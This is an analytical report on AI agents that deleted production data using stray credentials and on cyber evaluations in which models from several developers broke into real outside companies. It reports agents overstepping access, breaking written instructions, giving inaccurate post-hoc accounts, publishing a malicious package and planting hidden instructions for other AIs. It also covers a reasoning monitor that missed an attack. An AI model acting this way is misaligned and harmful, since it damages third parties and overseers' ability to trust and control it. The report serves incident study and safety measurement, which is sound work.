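PocketOS makes software that car-rental firms use to manage bookings, payments and vehicles. On Friday 24 April 2026, an agent was doing a routine task in the company's staging environment, using Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 in Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent. The company's founder, Jer Crane, gave his side of the story about 30 hours later in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*.

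The agent ran into a credential mismatch and tried to fix it by deleting a volume, a unit of disk storage at Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's systems. It searched for a credential and found a Railway token in a file unrelated to the task. Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains. The agent used it to send Railway a single `volumeDelete` request, and the production data was gone nine seconds later.

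Railway published its own account, by Mahmoud Abdelwahab, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. It lists four levels of access:

| Level | What it opens |
|---|---|
| Account token | Everything in the account, across all its workspaces |
| Workspace token | One workspace |
| Project token | One project, which the owner can narrow to one environment |
| OAuth | What a user has explicitly granted to an outside app |

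Crane's token was an account token, valid for every environment in the account. The agent was working on a staging task, but its request consisted of only a volume ID and the token, so nothing in it limited the deletion to staging. Railway's system accepted the token and deleted the volume. If the agent had found only a project token for staging, the same request should have failed. Neither Crane nor Abdelwahab explains how the agent got the ID of a production volume.

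Crane complained that Railway's tokens had no scopes and that each one was "effectively root", able to do anything. Abdelwahab answered that narrower tokens existed, but conceded that the page for creating them didn't make the choice obvious and that the easiest route gave too much access. This addressed only part of the complaint, because Crane also wanted to limit a token to certain operations, such as managing domains. The workspace and project levels, as Abdelwahab describes them, limit where a token works and not what it can do there, so a project token for production might still have deleted the volume.

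Crane and Abdelwahab also differ on backups. Crane wrote that Railway stored a volume's backups in the volume itself, and he quoted a line from Railway's documentation that wiping a volume deletes them all. The newest backup he could find was three months old. According to Abdelwahab, Railway also keeps "disaster backups" at another site, even for customers who haven't set up backups. He added that the old API route had made the customer's backups look unavailable in the dashboard. Both men may be accurately describing what they saw, since Crane could not see copies that only Railway's staff could reach. Abdelwahab doesn't specify which copy Railway used for the recovery.

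Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, eventually stepped in and helped restore the data within an hour, according to TechRadar's *It took 9 seconds*. Abdelwahab reported that the customer had all its data back. But the rental firms had already opened on Saturday morning without records of who was collecting a car. Crane had restored the three-month-old backup and spent the day rebuilding bookings from payment histories, calendars and emails.

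Railway's main change, announced in its *Changelog #0288*, was to delay volume deletions requested through the API by 48 hours. These had taken effect at once, while people who deleted a volume through the dashboard already had 48 hours to undo it. Railway also delays the deletion of the backups. The delay limits the damage from a bad request only if somebody notices within two days, and it doesn't reduce any token's permissions. Abdelwahab promised to revisit how customers choose a token's scope.

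He also recommends that agents connect through Railway's newer server for AI tools, which uses short-lived tokens and a fixed set of operations. His claim that this makes it impossible for an agent to "go rogue" is too strong, because an agent can still call a permitted operation on the wrong resource, or bypass the server by using an old account token it finds on the developer's machine.

### Instructions, approval and backups compared

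| | Replit | DataTalks.Club | PocketOS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Link to production | One database for development and live use | A state file that listed live resources | A token for the whole account |
| Written instruction | Make no changes without permission | Delete only the new resources | Never guess; ask before destructive git commands |
| Did a person agree to the deletion? | No | Yes, by mistake | No |
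| Source of the recovered data | A backup on Replit | A snapshot that AWS still held | Copies that Railway still held |

Written instructions did not prevent the loss in any of the three cases. At Replit, the agent ran a command that the instructions plainly prohibited. The PocketOS rules covered the agent's action less clearly. As the agent quoted it, the rule against destructive actions applied to git, a program that tracks changes to code, but the agent deleted a volume at a hosting company, which is not a git command. On a strict reading, the agent broke only the rule against guessing. Any written list of forbidden actions will probably have similar gaps.

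Asking a person to approve each destructive command would probably have saved the data at Replit and PocketOS, but Grigorev saw the proposal to run `terraform destroy` and approved it. He teaches Terraform and knew exactly what the command did, but he didn't know that the state file had changed. Terraform normally lists what it will destroy and waits for confirmation, and that list would have included the live database. But according to the timeline in his post, the command ran with automatic approval. A person approving a command needs to see which resources it will affect as well as what it does.

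Warnings can also fail by showing an agent how to skip them, according to Prisma, which makes database software. Prisma's tool used to ask for confirmation before resetting a database. When a program ran the tool with nobody at the keyboard, the tool stopped and printed the option that would skip the warning, such as `--accept-data-loss`. A person might stop and think at that point, but an agent trying to make the command succeed can treat the option as the next step. Prisma links this behaviour to a user's report that a request about a single database field ended with 87 deleted tables, because a settings file pointed to production.

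In all three main cases, the recovered data came from a copy that the agent's commands had not destroyed. Two of the owners had relied on backups that disappeared with the original data. Grigorev at first believed that v, the recoverable share in the loss formula, was close to 1. An hour or two later he feared it was close to 0, but a day later it turned out to be close to 1 because of a snapshot he hadn't known about. A team shouldn't count on a provider having such a copy. Even a complete restoration doesn't undo every loss, such as Grigorev's 24 hours offline and the rental firms' disrupted Saturday.

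### The agents' explanations

The press gave much attention to what the agents wrote afterwards. Replit's agent wrote that it had "panicked" and, according to Tom's Hardware, rated the data catastrophe 95 out of 100. The PocketOS agent listed the rules it had broken, and Crane called the list a confession and presented it as evidence.

The model generated each of these messages in reply to an upset owner who wanted to know why the agent had deleted the data. Its input was the earlier conversation, so it could repeat the commands and rules recorded there fairly accurately. The conversation doesn't record a motive such as panic, so the model can only produce a plausible account of one.

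The Replit agent also said that rollback was impossible, but Lemkin's data was restored. Lemkin told Fortune that he should have challenged the agent's statements about the database. The same caution applies to the PocketOS agent's statement that it had "guessed" the deletion would affect only staging. That may accurately describe what went wrong, but logs of what the agent read and ran would be better evidence. Researchers can learn more by replaying an incident many times with an instruction changed or an access token removed, and counting how often the agent still deletes the data.

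### Cases that nobody publishes

Almost nothing can be inferred from three incidents in ten months about how often this happens, because none of the accounts gives the number of agent sessions that had access to a live connection. The published cases are also an unusual selection. Lemkin and Grigorev already had large audiences, and Crane wanted publicity for his complaints about Cursor and Railway. A company that has restored its database has little reason to tell anyone about the deletion. Herb Sutter, a software engineer, wrote in *Poll* that he regularly hears of agents that unexpectedly deleted production data or took actions they had been told not to take. These reports are second-hand, but they suggest that there are more cases than the published ones.

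Near misses are even harder to find. Grigorev had one when he stopped Terraform halfway through creating duplicate resources. If he had deleted them by hand and done nothing more, he would probably never have written about it. Salomon and colleagues described two harmless deletions of production tables, which were discovered only because a security team reviewed them.

Registries of AI incidents don't fill this gap, since most of their entries start from press reports. They can also preserve early accounts that later reports contradict. OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), a machine-written entry dated three days after the deletion, lists "significant data loss" among the harms. This agrees with Crane's first post, but Railway later reported that it had recovered everything. Anyone who used the entry to count permanent losses would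 include a loss that, by Railway's account, lasted only a few days.

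## Case reports of capability evaluations that reached outside organisations

Between July and September 2026, four AI developers and a government institute disclosed accidents in which agents under test attacked systems belonging to outsiders, whereas Lemkin, Grigorev and Crane had lost their own data.

The tests were all capability evaluations of hacking skill. A common format is the capture-the-flag exercise, in which the evaluator invents a company, hides secret information (the flag) on a machine in a simulated network, and tells the agent to break in and retrieve it. These tests often run without the filters that block hacking in released products.

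The danger in such an exercise comes from the network connection, because an agent instructed to attack may attack whatever it can reach. The company and its customers are fictional, so anyone who assessed the environment only by its contents would find nothing of value and put the exposure at about zero.

### Anthropic's review of 141,006 runs

On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that models in an isolated evaluation had gained access to the production systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. The models got out of the test environment through a permitted connection to an internal service for installing software. Anthropic then searched its own records for similar incidents and published the results on 30 July.

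Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 runs in which Claude could have obtained internet access. The review began on 23 July, and Anthropic stopped all its cyber evaluations that day. By 24 July it had found three incidents across six runs, the earliest from April. All six runs took place in environments built by Irregular, a security firm that tests models for several AI developers. Anthropic at first managed to reach two of the affected organisations, and neither had noticed the intrusion.

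In every case, the prompt said that Claude was in a simulation and had no internet access, but the machines were connected to the internet. Anthropic attributes this to a misunderstanding with Irregular and, elsewhere in the same post, to a misconfiguration that neither company knew about. The prompt also did not limit where Claude could look for the flag.

A false statement in a prompt can mislead a model in the same way as an out-of-date "(STAGING)" note in a tool's description. Evaluators fill these exercises with realistic details, so a model told it has no internet access can mistake a real website for part of the exercise. Anthropic thinks Claude might have behaved differently if the prompt had disclosed the connection. It now asks outside evaluators to phrase limits as instructions ("You should not access the internet") rather than as claims about the environment, according to Anthropic's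 *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

Four of the six runs attacked the same company because Irregular had given the fictional target a name that matched the domain of the company's active website. Claude Opus 4.7 had trouble reaching the simulated target, found the real company online and broke in. It extracted credentials and got into a database with several hundred rows of production data. Anthropic later added that the model had downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records.

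In another run, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on PyPI, the public registry from which most Python programmers install code. The model expected the fictional company's computers to install it. The package stayed online for about an hour, and 15 real systems downloaded and ran it. One was a security company's scanner, which routinely installs new packages to check them for malware. The model obtained the security company's credentials from the scanner and used them to get further into the company's systems.

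Mythos 5 had not chosen this company as a target and had no information about it. A team listing the hosts its agent might contact would not have included the scanner, because the scanner fetched the package itself. An agent that can publish can affect anyone who installs or opens what it publishes.

In the third incident, an unreleased research model could not reach its fictional target, so it scanned about 9,000 targets on the internet and broke into one company's application.

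In five of the six runs, the agent looked elsewhere after failing to reach its intended target. A broken exercise raises the chance of a harmful action in the same way as a faulty mock that always returns an error.

### What one run in 23,500 measures

Anthropic's rate was six runs out of 141,006, or about 1 in 23,500. The founders' accounts of deleted databases don't include a rate. But another team could not use Anthropic's rate to predict its own.

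The rate combines the share of runs that had real internet access with the chance that an agent with access would attack an outside organisation. Anthropic's July post does not separate the two. If, for example, one run in a hundred had access, about 1 in 235 of those runs ended in an intrusion. A team whose test environment is always connected to the internet would need this second rate to estimate its risk.

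The six runs were also not independent, because four came from one exercise with an unlucky name. With a different name, the count might have been two, or about 1 run in 70,500.

Anthropic's count was also incomplete, because the AI agent it used to search the transcripts missed a set from runs that turned out to have internet access. In August, while collecting transcripts for an outside review, Anthropic found a fourth incident, which dated from January 2026 and involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. It disclosed this on 9 September, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic reports fourth cybersecurity incident with early version of Claude*.

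Anthropic then widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts. An automated first pass flagged 9.2 million of them, which Claude then reviewed. The search found the same four incidents, now seven runs in all, and nothing else as severe. The resulting rate, about 1 in 69 million, is far lower than the earlier 1 in 23,500 because the wider search included training records and many tests that had nothing to do with hacking, not because the models' behaviour had improved.

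### How the models responded to signs that the targets were real

These models write out their reasoning before they act, and Anthropic's July account relied mainly on those notes.

Opus 4.7 eventually wrote that the company was real in all four of its runs, but it did not stop in any of them. In two of the runs, it reasoned that the real company must be part of the exercise.

Early on, Mythos 5 wrote that if this were the real internet, publishing the package would be a real attack and "NOT okay". It then decided that it was in a simulation, partly because the systems' clocks showed the year 2026, and never reconsidered. When automated scanners began to install the package, Mythos 5 mistook them for scripted actors in the exercise.

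For most of its run, the research model treated the machines it found as simulated. It later worked out that the system it had broken into belonged to a cloud account unrelated to the exercise, concluded that the target was real, and stopped.

The research model was the newest of the three. Anthropic noted the apparent progress but warned that three isolated incidents were not a controlled comparison. The models had faced different exercises and come across different evidence.

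In September, Anthropic reported that when it restarted the research model from points in its recorded run, the model continued attacking in most of the reruns. Its decision to stop in the original run may therefore have been luck.

The fourth incident has been studied less than the others. In it, an early version of Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after trying and failing to abort its task, which suggests that an exercise should give the agent a way to abort.

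### Incidents at OpenAI, Meta and Google

Irregular's tests led to similar intrusions by models from three other developers.

OpenAI (2026) reported on 4 August that a model had broken into a real website during one of Irregular's exercises. The circumstances were close to those of the Opus 4.7 runs. The instructions ruled out internet access, but the environment had it by mistake. The fictional target also shared its name with a real domain. The model found and used credentials for operating the site. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic named the site, so outsiders cannot tell whether both companies' models attacked the same one.

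Meta's incident became public through the press. In *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing*, Mann cited a person familiar with the matter who said that Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 had breached a company and changed its internal systems. Meta was less specific in a statement quoted by CTV News, saying that the model had "exploited a security vulnerability in a third-party service" and blaming a misconfiguration by Irregular for the internet access. The claim that the model changed the company's systems therefore depends on an unnamed source. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Meta Joins OpenAI and Anthropic in Reporting AI Exploit Incident*, Meta learned of the incident from Irregular and promised a full retrospective.

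Google's incidents happened in May, but Google confirmed them only in September, after The Wall Street Journal reported them. Hindustan Times' *Gemini hacked 3 AI companies during testing by cybersecurity firm* describes three cases. In one, a fictional company again had the same name as a real one, and Google's Gemini model got into the real company's service. In the other two, Gemini searched the web for the company's name, found public repositories containing other companies' credentials, and used those credentials.

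Those two cases show a limit of the reach procedure described earlier. If an agent has open internet access, a team cannot list everything it can reach, because the team can search a folder or a test database for stray credentials but not the whole public web.

Google's account is the most favourable to its own model. Heather Adkins, its vice president of security engineering, said Gemini had believed the websites were part of the test, according to ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026). Google also said it had not needed to announce the matter because its safety checks had worked as intended. According to Eastern Eye's *How did Google's Gemini end up hacking three real companies?*, Google said the model stopped in all three cases once it realised the companies were real, and that none of them was harmed. Google did not consider the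 behaviour to be misalignment, which means a model acting against its developers' intentions.

Gemini had already entered three companies' systems before it stopped, so it would be an overstatement to say that the checks worked, although stopping was clearly better than continuing. Anthropic's research model also stopped, but the reruns suggested that it usually would not have. Without similar reruns of Gemini, its three stops are weak evidence of what it would do next time.

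Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026) reports Irregular's statement that its incidents did not involve a "sandbox escape or a sophisticated cyber action". This is consistent with reports from Anthropic and OpenAI that their models had used a connection that was already open. However, it is a weak defence because Irregular's job included closing that connection. Matthew Mittelsteadt, a security expert at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, told Semafor that cutting off the internet was among "basic control measures". A person familiar with the matter said that Irregular had since cut off access entirely and would not restore it until it had a new process for containing models.

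The developers call the open connection a mistake, but a source told Axios that the sandbox had internet access to make the tests more realistic, and that the companies had not fully agreed on procedures and safeguards (*Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing*, 2026). On that account, Irregular may have set up the machines as it intended while its customers expected something else. Anthropic's word "misunderstanding" fits this version, but "misconfiguration" does not. If the source is right, the companies need to agree in writing on what the setting should be, which a technician cannot resolve by changing it.

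### The UK institute's runs with live internet

UK AISI had connected its agents to the internet on purpose, so that they could download tools and work under the same conditions as a capable human attacker. It had also switched off the developers' filters against hacking.

UK AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of seven models on two cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for practising attacks. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet between 25 and 28 July 2026. The published totals imply this breakdown:

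| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Unsanctioned actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

In the most serious case, a Mythos 5 agent tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project. It invented several identities and used them to press the project's maintainer to accept the code, but the maintainer refused. The agent also sent files and messages to real people and planted hidden instructions where other AI systems might read them. The attempts failed and the institute found no harm, but it admitted that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided and that this depended on people being alert.

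UK AISI recorded an unsanctioned action in 8% of runs, almost 2,000 times Anthropic's rate, but the two rates measure different things. UK AISI counted any action beyond the permitted scope, including registering an account with an outside service, and all of its tests had internet access. Anthropic counted only successful break-ins, and most of its tests should have had no internet access.

The runs also influenced one another through GitHub, a public site where programmers share code. UK AISI had isolated the agents from its other systems in virtual machines, but they could all reach GitHub. One agent left messages there offering to collaborate with others on the same challenge, along with accounts that later agents found and reused. According to OpenAI, GPT-5.6 Sol picked up a GitHub access token that another developer's agent had left in public.

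The network settings were as the institute intended, so checking them beforehand would not have helped here, though it might have prevented the incidents at Irregular. The institute says its mistake was to keep accepting a risk it had judged tolerable for earlier, weaker models. It now intends to require a justification each time it grants internet access.

UK AISI detected its incident much sooner than Anthropic, which took roughly seven months to find its January incident. UK AISI's security team noticed unusual traffic on 28 July, within three days of the first unsanctioned action, and contained the incident about an hour after discovering it. The team found it through general security monitoring, as nobody was watching the evaluation while it ran.

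### Set-up or model behaviour

Everyone agrees that the open connections at Irregular were a fault, but there is disagreement over whether the models were also at fault. Sealing the test environment would solve the problem if the models were not at fault, but otherwise the same conduct might reappear wherever such a model has a live connection.

In July, Anthropic called its incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure", where a harness is the software that runs a model through a test. Its reasons were that the prompt instructed Claude to attack, falsely stated that there was no internet access, and did not rule out any targets. Claude did not need to break out of anything, and Anthropic found no sign of a model pursuing a goal of its own. Google took a similar view of Gemini. *Gemini hacked multiple companies in cybersecurity test gone awry* (Kerns,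 2026), an article on the technology site Android Authority, also attributed the Google case to human error.

The incidents give this view some support, because models that four developers had trained separately broke into real organisations in tests by the same firm. The firm's environments are an obvious common cause. However, models from different developers may also share a tendency to persist with a task, which an open connection would reveal in all of them.

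Anthropic had changed its position by September. On 31 August it wrote that the incidents reflected a failure of operational security and two problems with the models. In its September assessment, it called these problems biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence to justify what it is doing, and recklessness, a willingness to cause harm in the narrow pursuit of a task. Anthropic also conceded that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based on what Claude had written. A company has little to gain from finding fault with its own product, so this reversal deserves more weight than the original defence.

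The evidence that a sincere belief in the simulation did not drive the attack is strongest for Mythos 5. Anthropic restarted the model from various points in the recorded run and edited what it saw. When the edits made it clearer that the internet was real, the model acknowledged possible harm more often, but its actions barely changed. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. If a sincere belief in the simulation had been driving the attack, weakening that belief should have made the model more hesitant. Several times during the original run, the model had also responded to signs that the internet was real by noting that its next step would work whether or not it was.

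In another comparison, Anthropic showed separate copies of Mythos 5 the results of individual tool calls without the rest of the run. The copies were much more likely than the original to think the results came from a real system. So the model could recognise the signs, but it discounted them while working on the task. It may have done so innocently, because unlike the copies, it had already spent hours working in an environment that the prompt described as simulated. Anthropic also checked the model's internal activity for signs that it differed from the written reasoning, and described the results as only weakly suggestive.

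Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was real but attacked anyway, assuming that a company with the right name on a reachable network must be in scope. It attacked significantly less often when Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, so a sentence in the prompt about permitted targets might have prevented some of the damage. This supports the criticism of the set-up but does not excuse the model, which hardly ever questioned whether it had permission.

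Anthropic also built a simulated version of the Mythos 5 scenario and ran several models through it. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, while the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time. With the set-up held constant, the choice of model made a large difference. The newer models acted harmfully only after writing that the environment was simulated, and this time they were right, so the 30% may not carry over to live systems. (How well models can tell a test from reality is a research question in itself.)

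UK AISI accepted that the design of its evaluation had partly led to agents going out of bounds. In some runs, an error in the prompt led the agent to believe that it could not solve the task without going beyond the intended scope. According to OpenAI, the prompt listed permitted targets and some forbidden ones but did not explain how agents could use the open internet. However, agents also went out of bounds in some runs where they had everything they needed to solve the task as intended. The institute could not determine when the main agent understood that it was dealing with real people.

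On the whole, the July explanation gave too little weight to the models' behaviour. The set-up determined whether the models could reach outside organisations, and Anthropic still thinks that isolation would have prevented its four incidents. But the models' behaviour affected how often they attacked and how far they went. For someone running a test, closing the connection is the safer remedy because it works whichever model is being tested.

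It is less clear what the incidents imply for ordinary use. Anthropic considers similar behaviour unlikely when nobody has told Claude to attack anything, and it found that the cyber filters on one of its released models would have blocked the three incidents it studied in depth. However, one type of monitor, which reads a model's reasoning after the fact, missed the Mythos 5 attack because the reasoning led it to treat the environment as simulated.

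### Outside reviews

Most of this evidence comes from the organisations that built the models or ran the tests. ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents* notes that METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, has published a review of OpenAI's Hugging Face incident. UK AISI intends to commission a review of its own runs.

Anthropic's agreement with METR covers all four of Anthropic's incidents and runs for an initial eight weeks. METR may read transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and Anthropic's employees may share confidential information with it. Anthropic has released the Mythos 5 transcript so other researchers can check its interpretation of that incident. In October, Anthropic gave METR's researchers the same access to internal systems as its own employees, according to *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level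 System Access* (Abdullahi, 2026).

METR's first publication about Anthropic after that announcement was on a different subject. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assessed part of a company report from August. The reviewers described their work as relatively lightweight and based it only on that report, without the new access. Anthropic could veto publication but removed nothing. As of 20 October, the date of the review, METR does not appear to have published any findings on the four incidents.

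METR (2026) reported on 31 August that an initial scan of its records had found no evidence of agents hacking third parties during its evaluations, and promised a more detailed update.

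## Surveys and field observation of what agents and test environments can reach

The incidents described so far show that test environments can have live connections, but nobody appears to have published a count of how many do based on a random sample. The nearest substitutes are staff surveys, reports from monitoring tools, searches of public code and a study of bug reports. Most of this evidence comes from security vendors, who usually sell products or services to address the problem they measured.

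### What staff report about agents' access

1Password, which sells a password manager and tools for controlling what agents can access, surveyed 1,000 full-time employees of US firms with at least 250 staff between 26 May and 3 June 2026. Half worked in IT or security and half in software development. Atwell (2026) reports in *1Password's research finds AI agent adoption is outpacing governance* that 71% said AI agents have access to sensitive data, such as customer information or HR records. At 41% of organisations, agents were accessing data that nobody had approved for them. Among developers, 40% gave agents persistent access, which continues after the task is finished.

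The 71% figure includes access that agents need to do their jobs, such as reading customer records to answer customers' questions, whether or not any harm followed.

The 41% is closer to a measure of faults, but 1Password surveyed employees, so it is the share of respondents who believed this was happening at their company. Atwell admits that "no one can truthfully offer more than a best guess" about which systems agents access. Many respondents also said they could not fully see which agents were using credentials.

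The 40% figure is probably the most reliable of the three because developers were describing their own practice, but it doesn't show which systems the access reaches. Another 1Password post, apparently about the same survey, applies it to "technical employees" in general, not just developers.

The published results don't separate test environments from production. According to Help Net Security's *Your AI agents can reach data no one approved*, 46% of the developers were running agents in production, so some of the reported access probably belongs to live agents.

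1Password asked people how they handle secrets such as API keys and let them choose several answers. Thirty per cent kept secrets in an environment file (settings that a program reads when it starts), 25% wrote them directly into code, scripts or configuration files, and 26% stored them as plain text in a remote code repository. An agent with shell access can often read these places. Although 60% used a dedicated vault, most respondents mixed secure and insecure methods, so a company with a vault may still have secrets in its project folders.

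Okta, which sells identity and access management, surveyed 292 senior executives for *AI Agents at Work 2026* (2026). Of these, 58% reported an AI-related security incident or a close call in the past year. The question combined the two, so this figure doesn't measure the rate of harm.

### Production data outside production

Perforce sells Delphix, a product that masks production data for use elsewhere. It has surveyed leaders of large enterprises three times about "non-production" environments. Perforce's *High Confidence, Persistent Risk* (2026) applies the term to business analysis and the training of AI models as well as to development, testing and staging.

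The first edition of Perforce's survey, announced in August 2024, found that 86% of organisations allowed "data compliance exceptions" in these environments (Perforce, 2024). IT Brew's *When a test platform fails* reports a sample of 250 organisations. Perforce's *The 2025 State of Data Compliance and Security Report* (2025) surveyed 280 leaders. Perforce released the latest edition on 21 July 2026 and named Hanover Research as its partner (Perforce, 2026). Perforce's *Respondents Snapshot* (2026) lists 518 respondents in nine countries for that edition.

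| Edition | Sample | Allow exceptions | Had a data breach or theft outside production |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 250 | 86% | 54% |
| 2025 | 280 | 84% | 60% |
| 2026 | 518 | 84% | 34% |

The question behind the second-last column was broader than whether companies put raw customer data in their test systems. In 2026, Perforce asked when organisations allow exceptions and let respondents choose several answers. The most common answers were that the organisation uses data minimisation (48%) and that it allows a limited data set (38%), both of which suggest using less data. A company that copies only three harmless columns into a test database could therefore count as allowing an exception.

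Only 29% of respondents chose "If business accepts the risk", the answer closest to an admission that sensitive data goes unprotected. The equivalent figure in 2025 was 10%, but Perforce asked that year whether organisations allowed exceptions, not when they allowed them, so the change in wording may explain part of the rise.

The breach figures are even harder to interpret. Perforce asked in both 2025 and 2026 whether companies had ever had a breach, and the share that said yes fell from 60% to 34%. Past breaches still count in later surveys, so the fall is unlikely to mean that companies became safer. The two groups of respondents probably differed, which is a reason to be careful with the other percentages too.

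In survey results from 2025, 95% of organisations used sensitive data in software testing at least sometimes, and 45% kept three to ten non-production copies of each production dataset. However, 95% also had a policy of masking data outside production, and the answers don't show how much of the test data was still readable.

Perforce's questions also concern data rather than connections. IT Brew reports that a few years ago the security architect Rob Forbes came across a major retailer that had connected a test platform for customer logins to production databases, so changes made in the test platform carried through to production. The retailer's answers to Perforce's survey would have looked much like those of a company testing on a separate copy of production data.

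### What agents read and published at work

Monitoring software can record what an agent read. NordLayer sells AI Scout, which tracks how employees use AI in browsers and desktop programs, according to TechRadar's *'What companies are facing today is an AI zoo'*. TechRadar's *'I leaked secrets'* describes a case that NordLayer found with AI Scout.

A quality assurance engineer asked a coding assistant to review proposed software changes. The project's instructions directed the assistant to an environment file for an access token to GitLab, a service for storing and reviewing code. The same file held production passwords, a token for the HR system and credentials for a business intelligence service. Over three weeks, the assistant read the whole file in ten sessions and sent its contents to an outside AI provider each time. When it later worked in a fresh copy of the project without the file,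 it printed all the computer's environment variables, which exposed more passwords.

TechRadar reports no misuse of the passwords, so this was a disclosure to a provider rather than damage to a live system. The company could have prevented the repeated disclosures by keeping the GitLab token in a separate file, but that would not have stopped the assistant from searching the environment variables without being told to.

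This is one case from a vendor promoting its monitoring tool, and the vendor gives no count of the sessions in which assistants read only what they needed. Still, it shows why self-reports can understate access. The engineer might have reported in a survey that the assistant had access to GitLab, when it could also read credentials for several other systems.

Product documentation can show what agents can access by default without relying on anyone's memory. According to GitLab's *Security considerations for editor extensions and CLI tools*, when its agents run on a developer's machine, their file tools work only inside the project's repository and skip files on its ignore list. Their shell commands can read files outside the repository and files on the ignore list, so adding a password file to the list does not hide it from those commands. The agents can also see every environment variable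 except three named tokens.

Glow, an endpoint security firm, found agents publishing company information while documenting their work. Developers had asked for screenshots to show that a visual change worked. The agents used the command line, which offered no way to attach images to a private GitHub project, so they uploaded the screenshots to public projects. TechRadar's *AI models are sharing sensitive data from tech companies* reports more than 13,000 screenshots from 343 organisations. While checking a fix to an internal billing screen, one manufacturer's agent uploaded images that included a utility company's billing records.

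Tom's Hardware reports in *AI agents inadvertently leak 13,000+ internal screenshots from 300 organizations* that in 93% of cases, the leaked screenshots were in repositories under the developer's own username. A team listing its agent's connections might have written "GitHub, private repository" and missed that the agent could also publish publicly from the developer's account.

### Credentials in public code

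GitGuardian, which sells tools for finding leaked credentials, counted more than 23.7 million of them on public GitHub in 2024, according to The Hacker News' *AI Agents and the Non‑Human Identity Crisis* (2025). That total covers all kinds of software, and most of the credentials may have nothing to do with agents.

Claude Code asks permission before it runs a command. If a developer answers "Yes, and don't ask again", it saves the exact command, including any password in it, to a settings file in the project folder. In November 2026, Apiiro, an application security company, counted public copies of this file on GitHub. Cybernews' *AI agents are leaking their owners' secrets on GitHub* reports that Apiiro found 104,185 copies in 103,617 repositories, with 2,539 exposed secrets in 1,994 of them. The secrets included a production database password and a live payment token.

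About 1.9% of the repositories therefore contained a secret. Cybernews also reports 1,105 repositories with "real" secrets, or about 1.1%, but does not explain why the two counts differ. Common scanners miss many of these passwords because they look for the standard format of a key, and a password typed into a command can be an ordinary word.

Help Net Security's *AI agents now hunt leaked GitHub secrets* (2026) describes how an attacker's agent can find and use a publicly leaked secret within minutes. Even if nobody publishes the file, a developer who once approved a command against production may leave the password in the project folder, where an agent could read it during a later test.

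Neither percentage measures the share of test environments with a live credential. Most of the affected repositories belong to individual developers, whose projects may have no production system. Companies keep most of their code private, and their developers may be less careful with a file that they don't expect outsiders to see. The share in company test environments could be higher or lower than either percentage.

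### Failures that users reported

Hasan and Biswas (2026), in *What Breaks When LLMs Code?*, studied what went wrong during everyday use of coding agents. They collected 16,586 GitHub issues (public bug reports and complaints) from the repositories of 13 coding models and tools. They had three language models vote on which issues described safety failures, which left 789. Human reviewers confirmed 547 of these.

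The reviewers sorted these into 33 types of risk under seven headings. One report could belong to several types. The types closest to the subject of reach are these:

| Type of failure | Reports, out of 547 |
|---|---|
| Breaking an explicit instruction | 221 |
| Destroying data, code or system files | 134 |
| Bypassing an access limit | 100 |
| Leaking secrets | 44 |
| Damaging the machine or the deployment process | 24 |

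In one of the reports, a developer asked an agent only to find out why an endpoint was returning an authorisation error. The agent searched the developer's machine, took secrets from an environment file and put them in a web request, which left them in an outside service's logs. Unlike the assistant in NordLayer's case, this agent found the file itself and used its contents.

Hasan and Biswas rated 326 of the 547 failures high or critical. They found that bug fixing and setup or configuration accounted for more than 65% of the incidents. Teams do a lot of that work in development and test environments, but the study's categories don't separate test systems from production. Many of the destructive actions probably never touched a live system. In the paper's example, an agent deleted 3,421 lines of working code, which is a serious loss for the developer but requires no connection to production.

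The counts can't be used to estimate p, the chance of a harmful action in one run. Dividing 547 by 16,586 gives 3.3%, but that is a share of complaints, and people don't file complaints about sessions that went well. Hasan and Biswas acknowledge this limit and treat their figures as concentrations among reported incidents. Some of their findings go further, such as the statement that the risk of catastrophic failure "scales directly with environmental autonomy". That may well be true, but showing it would require counting successful bug fixes as well as failed ones.

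The sample is also uneven because people are more likely to report severe failures, companies often resolve their incidents privately, and a few popular tools, such as Claude Code, account for many of the issues. The study still establishes that destructive actions and leaked secrets occur in ordinary work, without an attacker, and that the published deletion cases are not the only ones.

### What to record for each connection

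A better measurement would start with a random sample of test environments and an inspector who checks each one, instead of asking staff what they think their agents can access. For every connection, the inspector would need to record:

| Item | Reason |
|---|---|
| Whether it leads to a live resource, a copy or an imitation, and how the inspector checked | Labels and tool descriptions can be wrong |
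| What its credential permits, and when it expires | The credential may allow more than the tool does |
| Whether the agent can read the credential | If so, the agent can bypass the tool |
| Whether it gives access to real personal data or further credentials | A copy can still leak or lead to a live system |
| The number of runs with the connection available, and the number in which the agent used it | Having access differs from using it |
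| Harmful actions and near misses, with their cost and the share recovered | These give estimates of p, c and v |

The first four items require only an inspection, and the sample need not be large. If inspectors checked 300 randomly chosen environments and found that 30 had a live connection with permission to delete data, they would estimate that 10% of environments have one, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 7% to 14%. They would learn more about how common live connections are than they would from another survey of 1,000 employees.

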